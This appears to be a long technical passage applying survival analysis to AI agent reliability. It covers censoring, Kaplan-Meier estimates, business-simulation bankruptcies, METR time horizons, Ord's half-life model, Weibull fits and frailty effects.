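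For agents, the analyst should use the clock on which the suspected cause of failure accumulates. *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales* (2026), a Leiden University dissertation, explains that time scales stand in for the mechanisms that cause an event. Time since diagnosis, for example, may reflect the damage a cancer has done, while age reflects the body's capacity to withstand it.

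| Suspected cause | Main clock | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in individual actions | Actions | Real time |
| Text building up in the context window | Tokens since the window was last cleared | Actions |
| Fees and other costs in a simulated business | Simulated days | Actions |
| Outages, website changes and model updates | Calendar date | Actions and age of the run |

Recording a second clock lets the analyst check the choice of the first and convert results between the two. An operator usually wants to know how many days an agent will last, so a risk per action is useful only with a forecast of how many actions the agent will take each day. Recording both clocks takes little extra work if the harness logs the time, token count and simulated date with each action.

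When two causes are plausible, the analyst can estimate the hazard on two clocks at once. The Leiden dissertation fits a smooth surface in which the two horizontal axes are the clocks and the height is the hazard. This method needs many failures spread over both clocks, and business simulations with five runs per model produce too few.

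## Estimating failure times from few and unfinished runs

Once an analyst has defined failure and chosen how to measure time, each run gives either the time at which it failed or the time at which observation stopped. Long runs are expensive, so the analyst often has only a few, and some are still going when the results are due.

Suppose an operator gives six agents the same ongoing job, starts them on different dates and checks the records at the end of the month.

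| Run | Days observed | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Failed |
| B | 5 | Still working |
| C | 9 | Failed |
| D | 14 | Still working |
| E | 20 | Failed |
| F | 30 | Still working |

Runs B, D and F are right-censored. The operator knows that run B lasts more than five days, but not how much more.

If the operator drops the three unfinished runs, the others last 10.3 days on average. That estimate is too low because longer runs are more likely to be unfinished when observation stops, so this method tends to discard the best runs. Counting the unfinished runs as failures on their last observed day gives 13.3 days, which is also too low, since none of the three had failed. Counting them as survivors of the whole month gives a 50% chance of lasting 30 days, which is too high because B and D still had 25 and 16 days left.

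*Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default*, a chapter on credit risk, explains that for loans, too, dropping the unfinished ones biases the default rate in one direction and counting them as non-defaults biases it in the other. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, requiring that the survival times of systems that have not yet failed be kept, but its survival curves are hypothetical.

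### A Kaplan-Meier curve by hand

The Kaplan-Meier method uses every run for as long as the operator observed it. At each failure time, the analyst estimates the hazard by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs still under observation just before that time. Multiplying together the shares of runs that survived each failure time gives the survival curve, as in the step-by-step formula for S(n).

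| Day | Runs at risk | Failures | Share that survived | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 31% |

Run B leaves the count after day 5 without lowering the curve, but it still affects the estimate because it was one of the six runs at risk on day 2. The curve stays at 31% from day 20 to day 30 and gives no estimate after that. The estimated median life is 20 days, when the curve first reaches 50% or less.

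The first failure lowered the curve by 17 percentage points and the last by 31, because fewer runs were left by then. The end of the curve is therefore unreliable. A standard calculation (Greenwood's formula on a log-log scale) gives a 95% interval of 1% to 73% for survival to day 20. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests ending the plot where fewer than five patients remain at risk in any group. Here that would be day 5.

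The area under the curve up to a chosen time is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of days a run works within that period. For the first 30 days it is

2 × 1 + 7 × 0.833 + 11 × 0.625 + 10 × 0.3125 = 17.8 days

This average is useful when more than half the runs survive, because the curve then has no median. It depends on the chosen period, so two agents' averages are comparable only if they cover the same number of days.

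### Failures divided by exposure

If the hazard is constant, the analyst can estimate it from two totals. A run that failed at time t contributes λ exp(−λt) to the likelihood, which measures how well a rate λ fits the data. A run still working at time t contributes exp(−λt), the probability of lasting that long. With d failures and a total of E days observed, the product is λ^d exp(−λE), and it is largest when

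λ = d / E

The six runs had three failures in a combined 80 days, so the rate is 0.0375 per day and the half-life is 18.5 days. The estimated chance of lasting 30 days is 32%, close to the Kaplan-Meier figure of 31%. Because there were only three failures, this agreement is weak evidence that the hazard is constant.

Treating the number of failures as a Poisson count gives an approximate interval. For three failures, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 80 days gives a rate between 0.0077 and 0.11 per day, or a half-life between 6 and 90 days. The interval's width depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. With 30 failures, the upper limit would be about twice the lower one, instead of 14 times.

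### When nothing fails

Five runs without a failure may look like strong evidence of reliability. But if each run has a probability p of failing, all five succeed with probability (1 − p)^5. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

An agent that fails in 45% of its runs would still produce five clean ones 5% of the time. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval would run from 0 to 52%.)

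For larger samples, the bound is about 3/n for n runs, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Runs, none failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in twenty fails, an operator needs 59 runs in a row without a failure.

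The rule also works for time. If no run fails in E days of total operation and the hazard is constant, the upper bound on the rate is 3/E. Five clean runs of 30 days add up to 150 days, so the rate is at most 0.02 per day and the half-life is at least 35 days. Under a constant hazard, 150 clean runs of one day each would give the same bound. But none of those runs would reach day 30, so applying the bound there would assume that the thirtieth day is no riskier than the first.

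### Ten bankruptcies in 90 simulated years

E-Commerce Bench, the simulated year of running online stores, shows how much can be estimated from five runs per model. Fan and colleagues tested 18 models and started every run with ¥100,000. Costs leave the bank account immediately, but revenue from a sale becomes available only nine days after the agent ships the order, and the agent then has to withdraw it. A run ends in bankruptcy if the account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row.

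Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, and all ten came from four models. The intervals below are exact binomial ones.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | 95% interval for the risk of bankruptcy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Each of the other 14 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

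Two bankruptcies in five runs do not clearly show that a model is riskier than one with none in five. If two models were equally risky and two of their ten runs failed, both failures would come from the same model 44% of the time. An analyst also cannot pool the 14 models without bankruptcies and claim from their 70 runs that the risk is below about 4%, because those models were grouped for having no bankruptcies.

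The other 80 runs reached the end of the year. Each run also had a limit of 4,000 turns, but the longest took 3,599, so the limit never stopped a run. Because no runs were censored before day 365, the Kaplan-Meier curve up to then is the share of runs still going.

Fan and colleagues date three of the bankruptcies. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. By 3 January, one of them had too little in the bank to pay one day's operating costs. A Qwen3.5-Plus run lasted until day 130. Its agent had opened four stores on the first day and spent about three fifths of its money on stock in January. Sales never caught up, and storage fees exceeded ¥400 a day. The other seven bankruptcies appear only as crosses on charts, without dates, so most of the curve can only be given as a range.

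| Simulated day | Bankruptcies so far | Share of runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 17 | 2 | 97.8% |
| 130 | 3 to 10 | 88.9% to 96.7% |
| 365 | 10 | 88.9% |

The missing dates hardly affect the overall rate. The 80 runs that completed the year contribute 29,200 days, and the three bankruptcies with known dates contribute 164. The seven bankruptcies without known dates add between 119 and 2,555 days, depending on when they occurred. The rate is therefore between 3.1 and 3.4 bankruptcies per 10,000 simulated days.

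The dates are needed, however, to judge whether the hazard changes during the year. A constant rate would produce an average of about 0.5 bankruptcies in the first 17 days, and there were two. This is only a weak sign of early risk, because a Poisson count with an average of 0.5 reaches two or more about 9% of the time, and both runs used the same model.

GPT-5.5 is the only one of the four models whose curve can be drawn in full. It drops to 60% on day 17 and stays there, because the other three runs completed the year. A constant hazard fits this poorly. Two failures in 1,129 days give a rate of 0.0018 per day, which predicts that 97% of runs would survive past day 17. The pattern suggests that GPT-5.5's main danger was spending its money before any came in, but it was noticed in only five runs and should be tested on new ones. All the runs also used the same simulated market, so another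 market might produce a different curve.

### A study of 84,540 short runs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used far more runs, but each lasted at most 20 steps. It adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each step, which the prompt presents as a minute, the agent either waits or eats its marshmallow. Eating ends the run, and an agent that waits to the end receives two marshmallows.

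The experiment varied four factors. Agents either saw what other agents had done or were alone. Their assigned character was a child, an adult, a senior or of no stated age. The character craved marshmallows, liked them, was neutral or had no stated preference. A tool that let agents ask themselves questions was either compulsory or optional. This makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 combinations, or 512 cells across eight model families.

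To estimate the effect of each condition, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model:

ln( h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t)) ) = α_t + X_i β

Here h_i(t) is the hazard of run i at step t, and the left side is the logarithm of its odds. Each step has its own α_t, so the hazard can take any shape over time. X_i lists the run's conditions and model family, and β contains their effects. The data have one row for every step of every run, marked 1 if the agent ate at that step and 0 if it waited. An agent that eats at its fourth step adds three zeros and a one, and an agent that never eats adds only zeros. Ordinary logistic regression can then fit the model, and the censored runs need no special treatment.

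The assigned character had the largest effect. Compared with playing an adult, playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at any step by 8.65, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Characters with no stated preference had about a quarter of the odds of those that craved marshmallows. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%, while seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference. These differences compound over a run. If an adult character had a 0.5% chance of eating at each step, 90% of runs would last all 20 steps. With the child's odds, the chance per step would be 4.2%, and 43% of runs would last that long.

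Bogdanov and colleagues report that 14,025 of 84,540 agents ate early and give this as 17.6%, but the correct percentage is 16.6%. The higher figure matches an average over the 512 cells that counts small cells as much as large ones.

They also report an initial rate of 6.2%, described as the share that ate at minute 1. They number the steps from 0 to 19 in some places and from 1 to 20 in others, so minute 1 is probably the first decision. Every run is at risk at that step, so the 6.2% is also its hazard. For 82.4% of runs to last to the end, the hazard over the remaining 19 steps must have averaged about 0.7% per step. Roughly a third of the early endings therefore came at the first step.

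The reported median time to eating, 17 steps, can't be the median of all runs, because more than 80% never ate and the survival curve therefore never falls to 50%. The text presents 17 as the median among agents that did eat, but the restricted mean of 16.47 steps is too low for that. If runs that waited to the end count as 19 steps, they contribute 0.8245 × 19 = 15.67 to that mean. The other 0.80 comes from the 17.55% that ate, so those agents took about 4.6 steps on average. If half of them had taken 17 steps or more, their average would have been at least 8.5. A breakdown by social condition labels the medians as means across cells, so the 17 is probably an average of 512 cell medians, with the last step entered for cells in which fewer than half the agents ate.

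The steep early drop also does not describe every model. GPT-4o mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had an early spike and a second rise after minute 14. The regression allows the level of the hazard to differ between model families, but assumes that its shape over time is the same for all of them. Pooling unlike runs can also produce a falling hazard by itself. Moreover, eating the marshmallow is a permitted choice, and may be the natural one for an agent told to play a child with a craving. The study is therefore more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of how often agents break down.

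### Runs cut off because they were going badly

Kaplan-Meier curves and exposure estimates both assume that censoring is independent of failure. Among runs with the same recorded characteristics, those cut off on day 10 must have the same future risk of failure as those that continue. A fixed end date satisfies this assumption because it doesn't depend on how any particular run is going. Statisticians call censoring informative when the reason for stopping a run is related to its risk of failure.

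Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail on day 10, but on day 9 a supervisor notices trouble in 20 of those 40 and shuts them down. An analyst who treats the 20 as censored sees 20 failures among the 80 runs at risk on day 10, and estimates survival at 75%. Without the shutdowns, the estimate would have been 60%. The agents look more reliable because the supervisor removed runs that were about to fail.

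A spending limit can have the same effect without a supervisor. A struggling agent may repeat failed actions and reread files, so it uses up its tokens sooner than a healthy one. An analyst who treats its run as censored when the budget runs out is assuming that the run would have done as well as the healthy runs that continued.

The bias can also make agents look worse. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* describes borrowers who refinance elsewhere after their finances improve. The remaining loans are riskier, so the estimated default hazard is too high. Similarly, if E-Commerce Bench had a limit of 2,000 turns, like the message limit in Vending-Bench, it could have ended the safer runs first. The limit would have cut off a typical run of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 2,628 turns and never went bankrupt, but not a typical run of Qwen3.5-Plus, which averaged 800 turns and went bankrupt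 four times.

No test can fully confirm that censoring is independent, because the later failure times of censored runs are missing. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* recommends several partial checks. The analyst can compare the characteristics of runs that ended for different reasons. Another method gives extra weight to runs that resemble those that were cut off. If a supervisor stops four of every five runs with many recent errors, the remaining run counts as five. This weighting works only if the records contain the signs that the supervisor acted on.

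A sensitivity analysis measures how much the estimate depends on the missing outcomes. In the six-run example, if B and D had failed right after observation ended, one run in six (17%) would have lasted 30 days. If both had lasted 30 days, the figure would be 50%. Less extreme assumptions, that their later hazard was twice or half the estimated 0.0375 per day, give 24% or 39%. With only six runs, chance alone creates a wider range than that. Thousands of runs would shrink the range due to chance but not the bias from informative censoring.

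## The half-life model and the Weibull curves that followed

Most of the debate over how agents' hazard changes over time concerns one public dataset, which METR collects to estimate time horizons. The analyses use only each task's length and whether the agent passed it, not when it failed. An analyst can still draw a survival curve by counting success on a 60-minute task as survival to minute 60, and failure as a breakdown before then. Critics object that long tasks involve different work from short ones, so the curve may not show how risk changes within any one task.

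### How METR estimates a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are large research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

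Averaging only the successful attempts causes the same bias as dropping unfinished runs. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, within a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's reviewers check those that may have involved cheating. For each model METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

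p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR calls this a logistic curve, but it is the same as the log-logistic survival curve, with h as the median life. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracketed term equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the term is 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

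### The latest values

Nguyen and Fithian put the 50% horizon of GPT-4 at about four minutes. By March 2026, METR's highest estimate was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width of the interval to the small number of very long tasks, many of which have estimated rather than measured human completion times.

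If an agent passes nearly every task in the suite, its results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR (2026) noted when it released version 1.1 that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

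METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

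Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon of one work week therefore measures performance on tasks with a checkable answer, and is weaker evidence of performance on open-ended work of the same length.

### Ord's half-life

In May 2025, when the best agent's horizon was about an hour, Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. If task length is measured by how long a human takes and every minute carries the same risk of failure, the hazard is constant and an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 81% of the time on two-hour tasks.

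The other horizons follow from the exponential survival function. Setting exp(−λT_p) equal to p gives T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing by the 50% horizon removes λ:

T_p / T_50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Required success rate | Exact share of the 50% horizon | Ord's rounded share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 1/3 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1/7 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 1/70 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1/700 |

(Ord's PDF version gives 1/70 for 99.9% as well, which is a misprint.) The 80% figure is easy to check, because an agent that passes each of three stages 80% of the time passes all three 51% of the time.

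These ratios also give the delay between an agent completing a task half the time and completing it reliably, provided the survival curve they come from is accurate. The 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to reach the current 50% horizon. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR had found by early 2025, that takes about three and a half years, which Ord rounds to four. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it takes 22 months.

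#### Why the risk might be constant

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them can end the attempt. If the subtasks are equally long, equally risky and independent, the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of the task.

The subtasks can be unequal. Ord's more general condition is that the chance of success depends only on the total human time, however the work is divided. A 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks would all be equally hard to complete. The condition amounts to S(t + s) = S(t) × S(s), which only the exponential curve satisfies.

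The chain also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's part, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent that could repair Monday's errors on Tuesday would succeed more than 25% of the time, so Ord took a good exponential fit as indirect evidence that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

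#### The evidence in 2025

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six models. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some models and worse for others, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord made this comparison by eye and called for a formal test.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had estimated 15. The difference is well within the noise, and METR's later correction would probably narrow it, because until March 2026 a penalty term in the fit made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered the 80% horizons.

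METR had also found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. A hazard that stays constant during a task and halves every seven months would produce this, but Ord noted that equal growth does not require a constant hazard. If horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the survival curve stretches along the time axis and keeps its shape. Halving the hazard at all times doubles every horizon only when the hazard is constant, although Ord wrote that it does so on any curve. On a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by a third is enough to double them.

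The half-life model did not fit human performance. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combine people of different ability.

Ord claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant on this suite. The tasks were all scored automatically, involved no other agents and had generous resource limits. Ord left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of tasks.

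### Hamilton's Weibull fits

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested the assumption of a constant hazard by fitting Weibull curves, which reduce to Ord's model when the shape parameter κ is 1. Hamilton doubted that the risk of failure would stay constant because risks rarely do in medicine. The risk of death, for example, is high in infancy, low for decades, and then rises in old age.

The estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, so the hazard falls as tasks get longer. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord's two rough figures for people had already suggested a similar value, since a Weibull curve through 50% at an hour and a half and 20% at 12 hours has κ = 0.4.

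The hazard ten hours into a task is 23% of the hazard one hour in when κ = 0.37, 40% when κ = 0.6, and 79%, which is not far from constant, when κ = 0.9. Newer models had much lower values of λ, but κ showed no clear trend with a model's size or accuracy. Progress had come from the lower λ, which reduces the hazard at every length, while the shape of the curve had hardly changed. This is consistent with METR's 50% and 80% horizons having grown equally.

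The table gives curves with the same 50% horizon but different shapes.

| Shape | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 25% | 1/3.1 | 1/69 |
| κ = 0.9 | 82% | 27% | 1/3.5 | 1/110 |
| κ = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 |
| κ = 0.37 (people) | 66% | 41% | 1/21 | 1/93,000 |

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon, and fails more often on shorter ones, than an agent with a constant hazard (κ = 1). Someone who wants short, routine jobs done almost without error would be better off with the constant hazard.

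The last figure in the table shows why these curves can't be taken literally at the extremes. A person with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would have a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, which is shorter than any task.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters for each model, so only fit affected the comparison. The Weibull curve scored better for seven models and METR's for the other seven. A combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured METR's curve.

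### Ord's change of mind

Ord accepted the main finding within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded by κ being below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have been persuasive, because the Weibull family includes the exponential and so can never fit worse.

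All 14 estimates of the Weibull shape parameter are below 1, which is strong evidence against chance. If the hazard were constant and the estimates independent, each would be equally likely to fall above or below 1, and all 14 would fall below it about once in 16,000 times. But the estimates are not independent, because every model attempted the same tasks, and any feature of the task suite that flattens the curves would flatten all 14. The agreement between models is therefore much stronger evidence against noise in the individual runs than against a problem with the tasks or their recorded lengths.

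Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord had expected a low κ, like the human one. The estimate was similar to those for other models. METR's curve may partly explain this, since both horizons came from it. METR later showed that a few failures on very easy tasks can raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

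### Where the curves part

The choice of curve matters little near 50% success but a great deal at high reliability. GPT-5 is a useful example because *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's horizons for it at two success rates, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A log-logistic curve through those two points has β = 0.81, and a Weibull curve through them has κ = 0.67. The table adds a constant-hazard curve and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, both with the same 50% horizon.

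| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.81 | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 seconds |

The two middle curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% and differ by only about a minute at 90%, but the 99% horizon is twice as long on one as on the other. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic one.

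In principle, more data could show which curve fits better. On a 14-second task, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.67 predicts that GPT-5 fails 1% of the time, and the log-logistic curve predicts 0.56%. Telling those rates apart at the usual levels of significance and power would take about 3,500 independent attempts, but METR has only 66 very short tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

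METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, though the growth rate doesn't determine how long the horizon is.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible a priori, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. For an operator who needs 99% reliability, the half-life model's figure of 1/70 is best treated as optimistic, because every other curve in the table gives a shorter horizon.

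### What other choices do to the result

In March 2026 a METR researcher examined how much METR's horizons depend on the method of analysis by refitting the results with about a dozen alternatives. These included the Weibull curve, several flexible curves with no fixed formula, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, which allows for occasional failures on even trivial tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard method.

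METR tested the curves by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks and predicting the results on the missing family. The Weibull and most of the logistic curves did about equally well, so the tie Hamilton found was not specific to his method. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope β for every model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 26 models, where the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. Estimating a separate shape for each model seems to add more noise than information, which fits Hamilton's finding that κ shows no trend.

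The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is a simple measure of the survival curve's shape. It is 3.1 under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes, and it rises as the curve gets flatter. The ratio is therefore relevant to an apparent drift away from that model.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
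| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | About 10 |

On these figures, the hazard falls more steeply for newer models. METR's checks suggest that much of this steepening comes from the method. If all models share one slope, the horizons of Opus 4.6 become roughly 8.4 and 1.6 hours, and the ratio between them drops to about 5.

Failures on very easy tasks are one cause of the flat curve. Under METR's formula, a strong model is almost certain to pass a task that takes a few seconds, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve considerably. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from 10 to less than 5. The 50% horizon fell even though the results had improved, because changing the results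 on short tasks also strongly affects the curve's fit on long ones.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If some one-hour tasks are labelled as four hours and some four-hour tasks as one hour, success will appear to decline more gradually with length than it does. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error.

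For the Weibull fit to Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. These changes imply that κ rises from about 0.5 to about 0.66, which is closer to 1, so part of the falling hazard may come from badly measured tasks. But the correction is very uncertain, since METR found that adding a similar amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

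METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. The selection can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did very well on the five RE-Bench tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time varied much less than the horizons did, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

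Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They fitted one flexible curve for all 26 models, and it predicted the results better than a straight line did. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

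If one reads that result as a survival curve, the hazard would fall, stay near zero from minute 2 to minute 30, and then rise. A Weibull curve can't take that shape because its hazard can't change direction. With κ = 0.6 on METR's tasks, an agent's hazard falls on average between one-second and 20-hour tasks, but it could still rise over part of that range.

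## Differences between tasks and runs that imitate a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull models to data pooled across many tasks, and the results persuaded Ord that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. But if some tasks are riskier than others, the pooled hazard can fall even when no task becomes safer as the agent works on it.

Take an agent that does two kinds of task in equal numbers. Its hazard is always 0.1 per hour on the sturdy tasks and always 1 per hour on the fragile ones. An analyst who can't tell them apart sees only the pooled hazard:

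| Time | Runs still going | Share of these on fragile tasks | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 64% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 40% | 6% | 0.16 |
| 10 hours | 18% | 0.01% | 0.10 |

Runs on fragile tasks fail first, so the surviving runs are mostly on sturdy tasks. The cumulative hazard at two hours is 1.64 times the cumulative hazard at one hour, as it would be on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.71. This κ is within the range Hamilton found for leading models, even though the hazard on every task here is constant.

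### Frailty

Statisticians call a hidden difference in risk "frailty", an idea that comes from demography. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are sturdier on average, which hides part of the individual ageing.

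In the usual model, each task has a frailty Z that multiplies a shared hazard h₀(t). A task with Z = 2 is twice as risky at every moment as one with Z = 1. The pooled hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) × (average Z of the runs still going at t)

This average never rises. If h₀ is constant, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the remaining runs, so it stays flat only if all those runs have the same hazard.

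*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This pattern can appear even if no individual's risk falls. In one of the paper's calculations, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The overall hazard starts at 0.05 and drifts towards 0.01 as the higher-risk members leave the group faster.

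The pooled hazard can fall while individual risks rise. Vaupel and Yashin use this to explain why divorce rates rise in the early years of marriage and then fall. The same pattern would appear if the risk grew steadily in most marriages and the others were immune. For agents, suppose half the tasks never fail, and on the other half the hazard starts at zero and increases by 1 per hour for each hour of work. The pooled hazard is 0.38 after one hour, 0.24 after two and 0.03 after three. The risk to an agent on a failure-prone task rises every hour, but an analyst who saw only the pooled figures would think that older runs were safer.

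METR fits a separate curve for each model, so its curves don't mix strong models with weak ones, but each still mixes easy and hard tasks. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper on half-lives that a constant hazard could hold on every task without being visible in the combined curve.

### How mixed METR's tasks are

METR's results show large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, METR's usual six runs would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks, but they had the same result on about two thirds.

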